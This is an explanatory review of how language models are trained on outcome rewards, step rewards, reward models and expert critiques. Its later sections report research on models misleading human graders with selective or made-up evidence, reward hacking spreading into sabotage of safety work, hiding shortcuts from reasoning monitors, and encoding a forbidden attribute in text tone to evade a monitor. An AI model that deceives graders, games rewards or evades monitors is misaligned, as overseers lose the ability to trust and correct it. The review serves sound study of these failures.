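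A model may be able to learn to check steps without any step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts about the steps and predicts whether the outcome is correct. Training rewards only the prediction, yet the model also gets better at finding faulty steps, much as DeepMind's outcome reward model did. This should work when the outcome depends on whether the steps are sound. In the example of the canceled 6s, however, a faulty step leads to the right answer, so the model would be rewarded for approving a bad solution.

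### Are outcomes harder to learn from in theory?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from final answers doesn't take far more data than learning from a label for every step, even though a final answer contains less information.

A learner that sees only total rewards can find step rewards that fit the totals, then use them to predict the total for a new combination of steps. Similarly, if shop receipts show that an apple and a loaf cost $5, an apple and some milk cost $4, and a pear and a loaf cost $6, then a pear and some milk must cost $5 (6 + 4 − 5), although no receipt shows that combination or the price of any single item.

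The proof limits how wrong such a prediction can be. Leaving out a constant factor, the error is at most

H^1.5 × √(C × log(N/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts and N is the number of reward functions the learner considers. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. C measures how well the records cover the behavior we want to evaluate. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded policy did.

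C matters most. Suppose a task has ten yes-or-no choices, and the recorded attempts made each one by coin toss. A policy that always chooses yes does so twice as often as the recorded attempts at each choice, so C is 2. But it produces ten yeses in a row 1,024 times as often. Researchers had worried that learning from outcomes depended on this larger number, which doubles with every extra choice. Jia and colleagues showed that it need only depend on C, as learning from step feedback does.

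The result needs several assumptions:

- The records already exist, and the learner can't collect more.
- The total reward is the sum of rewards for the individual steps.
- The true reward function is among those the learner considers.
- The current situation contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.
- The records include the relevant actions often enough in each situation.

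Language models fit these assumptions badly because the situation is usually the whole text so far, which includes every earlier choice. In the example, C returns to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a common method of training on human preferences. Step feedback has the same poor coverage, so outcome feedback doesn't become worse by comparison, but the guarantee becomes too weak to be much use.

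Even with good coverage, training on outcomes could be "no more statistically difficult" than training on steps and still need much more data in practice. The formula requires 1,000 times as many attempts to keep the same guarantee for a task with ten times as many steps. It may overstate how many are needed, but the proof doesn't show that outcomes work equally well with realistic amounts of data.

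The assumption about sums also limits the theorem to the question of how to get good results, because it defines good steps as those that contribute to a good total. If a person labels step 2 wrong, that label isn't a share of the reward for answering 25%, and it can't be inferred from any number of correct final answers.

Jia and colleagues also found a flaw in how some developers use chance-of-success labels. Suppose a model can try to solve a problem by method A or method B, and picks either with equal probability. If it picks A, it succeeds 80% of the time whatever it does next. If it picks B, it succeeds 30% of the time, but it would always succeed if it took the best next step. Its chance of success before it picks a method is therefore 55%.

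| | Method A | Method B with the best next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the chance of success after each step | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 | 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 |
| Reward the change in that chance | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | −0.25 + 0.70 = 0.45 |
| Actual chance of success | 80% | 100% |

Rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of a correct answer favors the better method, while rewarding the chance itself favors the worse one. The changes add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, and both methods start with the same chance.

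Reinforcement learning on language models usually breaks the assumption about fixed records too, since the model keeps producing new attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own data, and gives a method that learns efficiently from outcomes under fairly broad conditions. But it also constructs a two-step task where, if d numbers describe the reward, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d when learning from outcomes and only roughly with d² when learning from step rewards.

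### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards and then graded proofs

Early in its work on R1, DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the developers' reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. The developers also thought that using a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and they would have had to keep retraining the reward model.

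Long reasoning also makes it harder to reward correct steps. R1 often tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. A score that multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct would punish the mistake even if the model later corrected it, which might discourage the model from trying uncertain ideas. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the key to better reasoning was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation.

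*VeriGate* (2026) accepts that scoring individual steps helps a model learn which parts of an attempt deserve credit, but warns against making a learned step judge the main source of reward.

DeepSeek soon ran into the limits of checking answers. A problem that asks for a proof has no final number to compare, and models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then declared them correct. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored each proof as a whole, giving 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The grader had to list the problems it found and give a score. Apart from a check on format, its reward was

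1 − |grader's score − mathematician's score|.

This meant the grader could be right for the wrong reason, like the model that canceled the 6s. If a mathematician gave a proof 0.5 for a gap in one step, the grader could report a nonexistent error in another step, give 0.5 and still get the full reward. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the errors the grader reported were real and justified its score, and they multiplied the reward by the checker's verdict. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. The rise probably overstates the improvement a little, because the same checker supplied both the reward and the measurement.

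Shao and colleagues then used the grader's scores to reward a model for writing proofs. About a quarter of the model's reward depended on how accurately it assessed its own proofs. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the researchers ran the grader on each new proof many times. If one reading has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, eight independent readings have a 94% chance. In the last two rounds of training, this automatic labeling replaced the mathematicians entirely. Repeated grading can catch flaws that the grader sometimes misses, but not ones it always misses.

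The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. On the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. DeepSeek had returned to rewarding sound reasoning, but its grader reads the whole argument, so nobody has to label individual steps or decide where one ends and the next begins.

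### Step rewards against answer rewards in 2026

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used reinforcement learning to train the same small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, with different rewards. The task was again GSM8K. The answer reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps.

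| Reward | Correct answers on 1,319 problems | Sound reasoning on 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half and half | 57.4% | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards produced accuracy ten points higher than answer rewards did. They also produced the least sound reasoning, contrary to what one would expect and to what the paper's abstract reports. The model trained only with step rewards wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated themselves or contradicted an earlier line. It could earn credit for each matching calculation even if the calculations didn't form a sensible argument.

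A small weight on the final answer seems to have fixed most of this with little loss of accuracy, though 45 problems are too few to be sure. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be luck, especially the odd result that a little step reward was worse than none.

The step reward also partly rewarded correct answers, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer. A reference solution shows only one way to solve a problem, so a model that found another valid method could lose credit. This matters less for grade-school arithmetic than for the harder problems on which Lightman and colleagues found step labels most useful. They withheld reference solutions from their labelers to avoid biasing them toward one method.

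## How does each kind of training go wrong when the model learns to game it?

The bootstrapping studies didn't test whether a model of a judge stays accurate when the material it scores is optimized to score well, as a language model's outputs are when it trains against a reward model. For example, nobody rewrote patients' questionnaires to raise their scores on Goldberg's formulas.

Suppose good proposals in the foundation's archive tend to cite more earlier work, and a formula fitted to the reviewers' scores gives one point for every ten references. This may work well on old proposals, since careful applicants read more. But a language model trained to write proposals that raise the score will soon include 300 references to gain 30 points. The number of references then no longer indicates quality, and the foundation could not have found this problem by testing the formula on old proposals.

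*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in any way the designers would not want, including but not limited to exploiting a reward model. In a well-known example from 2016, a program trained on a boat-racing game circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points. Every kind of reward can be hacked in some way, but the damage differs by kind.

### How hard can developers push against a reward model?

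If developers keep training a language model against a reward model, the reward model's scores usually keep rising after the true quality of the answers has started to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect, called *over-optimization*. Asking people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

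The simplest way to optimize is to write n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from that of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when every answer is as likely as before, and for the best of n answers it is

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of KL, they found that true quality follows

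quality = d·(α − β·d) for the best of n answers, and

quality = d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

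| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, and with these values choosing among 60,000 answers is about as good as choosing among four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they extended the data to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

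Random error alone doesn't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score two points above the mean then have a true quality one point above the mean, on average. Choosing higher scores still improves quality, though by only half as much as the score rises. For quality to fall, the reward model must make errors that differ from this noise, such as errors that grow as answers become stranger. Averaging away the judges' noise, which was the whole advantage of Goldberg's formulas, therefore gives little protection here.

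The labels always favored the answer that the large reward model scored higher, so they contained no noise. The over-optimization in this experiment therefore came entirely from the small models' errors in copying the large one. Human judges add a second source of error, the difference between what they prefer and what is actually good.

Training a language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model, can also lead to over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still starts from the rise and fall, and notes that Gao and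 colleagues found no clear law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Developers therefore can't simply calculate how many more comparisons would make a given amount of training safe.

Developers can stop training early, or penalize the model for moving far from where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Developers can also update the reward model with new expert feedback.

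### Convincing graders of wrong answers

Over-optimization would be less worrying if people could always see that the answers had become worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether they can. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Graders had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which graders had ten minutes to check and could run on their own test cases. The graders were 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program, and they were paid more for correct decisions. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

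| Task and source of the reward | Change in graders' approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers that graders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

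The models' answers were barely more correct after training. In the first row, the graders ended up doing worse than chance. The models more often quoted evidence selectively or made it up, and built consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

Nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception. The reward models learned from people who, as Wen and colleagues note, tend to miss subtle errors and approve of assertive, flattering or long answers. A method that detected planted bad behavior almost perfectly did no better than chance at detecting these misleading answers.

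The graders were in a hurry, and more time would presumably have helped, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people without a time limit. The models were also small by today's standards. But developers collect most of their feedback from people in a hurry, and a stronger model should be better at finding arguments that pass a quick check.

For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available, instead of using a reward model. They chose this reward after watching students check programs and seeing that the students mostly wrote a few easy tests. This is outcome-based training with a poor verifier, and it misled people just as the reward models did.

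### When the outcome check has a hole in it

A model can pass a programming test by writing the expected outputs into its code, without solving the problem. Better tests catch this trick. But the model makes millions of attempts, and if even one exploits another flaw in the tests, training reinforces it.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests, and sometimes tried to sabotage research on AI safety. They had given the model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the bad behavior elsewhere largely disappeared. One explanation is that a model learns something general about breaking rules when it cheats against instructions, but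 not when it has permission.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce these experiments with open models. The models consistently learned to cheat, but severe misbehavior followed in only some tests. So cheating does spread to other misbehavior in at least some settings, though how far seems to depend a lot on the model and the test.

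Models don't always discover cheats on their own. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports using many forms of reinforcement learning on programming tasks with known loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look. Anthropic's model had already seen descriptions of the cheats. Weaker models may fail to exploit some loopholes only because they never discover them.

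A more worrying possibility is that training teaches a model to pursue reward in general. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, during capability training, came to follow hints about what would be rewarded more than direct instructions. Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this tendency in versions of a model from different points in its training. They used invented documents to teach each version what its grader would favor and what another authority, such as the user or the law, would favor, then checked which it tried to satisfy. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model trained with verifiers, and did not find the effect. Too few models have been tested to say how common such reward-seeking is.

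Developers usually respond by adding a monitor that penalizes cheating. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes when this backfires. Suppose a model gains 1 point for succeeding and loses 2 if it is caught cheating. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time and dishonest ones 90%. If the monitor catches a fraction p of dishonest attempts, cheating earns 0.9 − 2p points on average, which is more than the 0.4 earned by honest attempts whenever p is below 25%.

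Raising the penalty to 10 lowers that threshold to 5%, but it also makes each bit of skill at evading the monitor worth five times as much. Baum argues that more training can therefore make a model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. Separate training in good behavior may not help enough, since a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

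*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news, but if Baum is right, it also matters how well the tests detect cheating that a model has learned to hide.

### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning?

Reasoning models often write down that they are about to take a shortcut. Google once penalized this by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

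In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

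These figures measure different things. If there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer telltale words when it did mention a hack. A developer who tracked only those words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the hacking got worse.

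In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, though it is only one comparison. OpenAI had similar accidents while training several released models and found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models' reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The harm from such a penalty probably depends on how strong it is and how long it lasts.

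*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* separates two parts of the reward. One depends only on the final output, such as whether the code passes its tests. The other depends only on the text of the reasoning, such as a monitor's penalty. In Google's run, the two conflicted. Taking the shortcut still raised the first part, but mentioning it in the reasoning lowered the second, so the model could get the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

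Rewarding a model's visible reasoning differs from rewarding sound reasoning, because the answer comes from calculations inside the network and the written text may leave out part of what influenced them. Suppose the foundation's grader favors famous universities, and training penalizes any mention of them. The grader might learn to ignore the university, or it might learn to write that the applicants have "an excellent research environment" and give the same score as before. The second change is often easier to learn, and anyone who reads only the text couldn't tell which one had happened.

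The problem is smaller when the text itself is the product. If every line of a proof follows from the ones before, it doesn't matter how the model found them, which is why DeepSeek could reward its model for well-argued proofs. But when people read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, rewarding that reasoning makes it less reliable evidence. In the reproduction of Anthropic's experiments, the reasoning became misleading even without a penalty on it. When the researchers penalized models for moving far from their starting point, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt.

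### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In some hacks, an early step does nothing wrong by itself but sets up a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to remove the incentive for these hacks, even if nobody can recognize them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it:

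reward now + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with a prediction:

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be.

The overseer, who may be a person or a model, makes the estimate without seeing what the step led to. A step that helps only through a plan the overseer doesn't understand gets no extra reward, so training doesn't teach the model to take it. This comes close to what Ought wanted from process supervision.

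In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

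With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant, where the correct answer in the rigged data was to accept, it described the finances favorably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it called the same finances a cause for concern, and the second step could then reject the loan.

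With MONA, the first step received no reward based on the later decision, so hiding a signal in the summary did not increase the model's reward. Changing the nationality no longer changed the model's decisions. Its score was lower than the other model's, and about the best possible without using nationality.

MONA's lower score was acceptable in the loan task because the extra points came from discrimination, but in Go it would be a real loss. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught AlphaGo its most famous move against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. They developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't follow. They don't recommend it for present systems and suggest better monitoring first.

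MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as flattering the overseer or writing the expected test outputs into the code. Since the overseer's estimate is an expert judgment, it brings back the biases that experts share.

The estimate must also stay independent of results. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task from each summary, and they took the estimate from its decision. The model soon learned to signal the nationality to the frozen copy. Many developers use almost the same procedure to label steps with a chance of success, so those labels wouldn't provide the protection that MONA is meant to give.

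### Is imitation safer?

A model trained by imitation has no comparable score to game. The best possible imitator does exactly what the people in its data would do. When a model is trained on a judge's approval instead, nobody knows what answer would win the highest possible approval. It might be very good or very manipulative.

But an imitator also copies people's faults. The St George's program reproduced an admissions panel's prejudice, and a language model can pick up any error that is common in its training text. In 2021, Lin and colleagues asked language models questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The largest models were generally the least truthful, since they were better at predicting what people say. The same year, OpenAI found that its programming model Codex wrote worse code when continuing code with subtle bugs, because good code would have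 been a poor prediction of what came next. People also flatter, lie and cut corners, so an imitator can learn to do those things without being rewarded for them.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that such faults would at least stay on a human scale. They reason that no human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a system that did so would be easy to tell apart from a human, whereas an advanced imitator should be hard to tell apart from one. Their argument covers only extinction, so an imitator could still commit fraud or show prejudice.

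They answer six arguments to the contrary, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others. Most of these describe how a process inside the imitator could take control of it. In one version, called deceptive alignment, training happens to produce a network with a goal of its own. The network imitates people well during training because doing so serves its goal, then stops when it gets the chance. Ordinary tests might not catch such a network, because its imitation would be excellent until then.

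*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a partial answer by describing an idealized imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. The imitator considers many possible models of the person and deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. Suppose one plausible model puts the person's chance of approving a payment at 70% and of refusing it at 30%, while another puts them at 60% and 40%. The imitator could take the lower figure for each action, approving 60% of the time, refusing 30%, and asking the person in the remaining 10%.

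If one of the plausible models describes the person correctly, a treacherous model can't make the imitator do something that the correct one rules out. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge. They also show that the imitator's requests for help quickly become rare. Present language models don't work this way, because they have a single set of weights and don't keep a list of rival models of the person.

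Other critics dispute the argument's first premise. No human has ever had the power to dominate everyone else, so we have no record of what people would do with it, and some would surely abuse it. Defenders reply that even a tyrant would want subjects, and that many imitators would exist at once, none of which would gain such power overnight. This makes extinction look less likely than oppression, but it gives little reason to think oppression is unlikely. Large groups of people also do things that no single member would choose, and a million imitators working together may do the same.

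A more practical objection is that few developers would stop at imitation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) grants that imitation has safety benefits, but argues that there is no reason to expect it to produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. That claim is too strong, since the chess models outplayed the players they imitated, but developers who want new mathematics or better strategies still have good reason to add rewards.

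A common compromise is to train on rewards while penalizing the model for straying from an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't reliably control a capable system. One difficulty is that an imitator can't be certain what a person would never do, so it assigns a little probability to almost every action. If it gives a harmful action a probability of one in a thousand, the usual penalty for always taking that action is proportional to the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9. At one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, so the penalty only doubles. A system will still take the action if the reward for it is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

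## What can a model be trained on when outcomes are late, rare or missing?

When outcomes are missing, developers usually train models on expert judgment instead. But experts also learn from outcomes, so their judgment may not be very reliable where outcomes are scarce.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was excellent. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Both conditions seem to have held for nurses in a newborn intensive care unit, who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviewers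 later worked out which cues they used, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Many professionals get good feedback on some of their judgments and poor feedback on others. An intelligence analyst soon learns whether a short-term prediction came true, but Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Experts don't reliably notice the difference. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, even though figures from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. So developers can't find good judges by asking experts how confident they are.

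Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges. Many of the bootstrapping studies used people from the second group. Models may improve less on experts who get better feedback, such as the weather forecasters, whose models did not outperform them.

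Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. A model trained on either his predictions or his patients' outcomes would have learned that his hunches were excellent.

Better training helps only if the available cues can help predict the outcome. Tetlock found in 2005 that experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that such events are essentially unpredictable. If so, Re in the lens model equation would be near zero, and no weighted sum of the cues could predict well. But Tetlock's result doesn't prove that the events are unpredictable, because experts and newspaper readers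 would also tie if useful patterns existed and neither group had received the feedback needed to learn them.

### How much do people learn from outcomes?

Even experts who see outcomes may learn little from them. Karelaia and Hogarth compared judges' accuracy before and after practice in 138 environments. On average, validity rose by 0.18, from 0.41. The table shows the gains by kind of feedback, and some judges received more than one kind.

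| Feedback during practice | Environments | Validity at the start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the cues really relate to the criterion | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| How the judges themselves weighed the cues | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The raw gains are misleading because judges who start low have more room to improve. After adjusting for this and for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcomes helped. Information about the task helped judges get the weights right and apply them consistently, but its effect on validity wasn't statistically clear.

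People may learn so little from outcomes partly because a single outcome depends heavily on luck. Suppose sound projects succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 40%. If a reviewer follows one of each, the sound project does better in 36% of such pairs, the weak one does better in 16%, and the rest are ties. A reviewer who adjusts her views after each result will often adjust them in the wrong direction. A statistical model does better because it is fitted to hundreds of results at once.

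Information about the task can't easily replace outcomes, because without outcomes nobody knows the right weights. The researchers in these studies could tell judges the weights because they had written the rule themselves or had estimated it from outcomes.

### What feedback do policy, philosophy and alignment research offer?

The results of a long-range policy, such as a pension reform, arrive decades later, when many other things have changed, and nobody sees what would have happened without the reform. Some feedback comes sooner, such as whether people comply with the law and whether its costs match the forecasts. Models can learn from this early feedback, as the forecasting bots learned from questions that resolved within months. But Kahneman and Klein warn that skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a related one. A financial analyst may be good at predicting whether a company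 will succeed but unable to tell whether its shares are cheap.

Philosophy usually has no outcome to wait for. A philosopher gets feedback from colleagues who raise objections and counterexamples, and some mistakes, such as contradictions, are easy to demonstrate once found. For questions about values, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests defining the right answer as the one people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding their biases. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*. According to the paper, people would probably still disagree after reaching it. No one can observe this equilibrium, so an expert's rating of a philosophical argument is an estimate that nobody can check.

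AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, gets some outcomes quickly and others late, if at all. An experiment on a current model may give a result within a week. But no one can know whether the same method would work on a system much more capable than its overseers until someone builds one, and by then a failure could be hard to notice or undo. So researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running partly by weighing arguments.

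### Learning from an expert's written criticism

In all three fields, experts can still judge some work, but not the huge number of attempts that reinforcement learning produces. Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much training a small amount of expert attention can support in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the best first experiment for a proposed alignment research project, using about 300 real proposals.

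The "expert" in each case was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus, which wrote a detailed critique and gave a score from 0 to 100. A copy of the weaker model served as the reward model. The training went in rounds:

1. Train the writer against the reward model for a while, ideally stopping when the expert's scores begin to fall.
2. Ask the expert to criticize a sample of the writer's latest work.
3. Update the reward model with those critiques and continue.

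To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton also trained each writer directly on the order of 100,000 expert scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved with fewer expert scores.

| How the reward model learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
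| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Through a rubric or examples in its prompt | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer critiques | Up to 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Through repeated retraining on the critiques | 100% with 3 times fewer, or about 80% with up to 20 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Changing the reward model's prompt took few resources but recovered at most about a third of the improvement. For research plans, it was no better than leaving the reward model unchanged. Retraining the reward model worked much better, though with too few critiques, retraining at first made it agree less with the expert.

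The written criticism mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only to predict the scores led to over-optimization within 200 training steps in every round, while one trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both. This may suit human experts, many of whom would rather explain what is wrong with a plan than choose between a score of 62 and 66.

Fresh criticism also mattered. Ye and Benton restarted the story training with reward models from different rounds. The reward model trained only on the writer's original stories couldn't recover the full improvement, but those from the next two rounds could. A reward model needs to be trained on the kinds of stories that the writer's training will later produce. Its agreement with the expert beforehand is only a rough guide to how well it will work, because the expert's scores sometimes fell even when the two agreed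 fairly well.

The main limitation is that the expert was an AI model, Opus, which also supplied the final measure of success. The experiment shows how easily a reward model can learn one judge's standards, but it doesn't test whether those standards are right. Human experts might also be harder to copy, although Opus's own scores typically varied by four or five points when it graded the same work again. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

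Even the reduced number of critiques would be a lot for people to write. Of the two retraining runs for research plans, the one that used fewer critiques began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. At half an hour each, the first 3,000 would take one expert about nine months of full-time work.

### Learning to judge arguments from human ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict human experts' ratings of critiques of arguments in the LMCA dataset. LMCA tests reasoning in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy.

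The model assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 6 and 7 a probability of 50% each, the rating is 6.5. Training pushes the probabilities toward a bell curve centered on the expert's rating, so it penalizes small errors much less than large ones.

The researchers measured error as the weighted share of critique pairs that the model ranked in a different order from the experts. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and error fell in all five. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In one split, longer training cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053 with only 262 rated critiques.

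Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques, especially ones written by AI models. In one test set, the experts rated 58 model-written critiques 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model rated 29% of these at 0.9 or above, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it rated none of either kind that highly. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it probably wasn't just giving low ratings to a fluent, confident style. It could still be using other superficial cues that survive rewording.

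Low error here means that the judge agrees with the experts, who had no outcomes to learn from. The experts' ratings can still be reliable, because judging a critique is often easier than settling the question it is about. A philosopher can see that a critique misreads an argument without knowing whether the argument's conclusion is true. But when a rating depends on which side the expert takes in a long-running dispute, the judge will learn the expert's side.

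Nobody has reported training a model to write arguments that this judge rates highly. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Ye and Benton's experiments give a specific reason for concern, because the reward model that failed fastest was, like this judge, trained on ratings with almost no written criticism.

### From questions people can check to questions they can't

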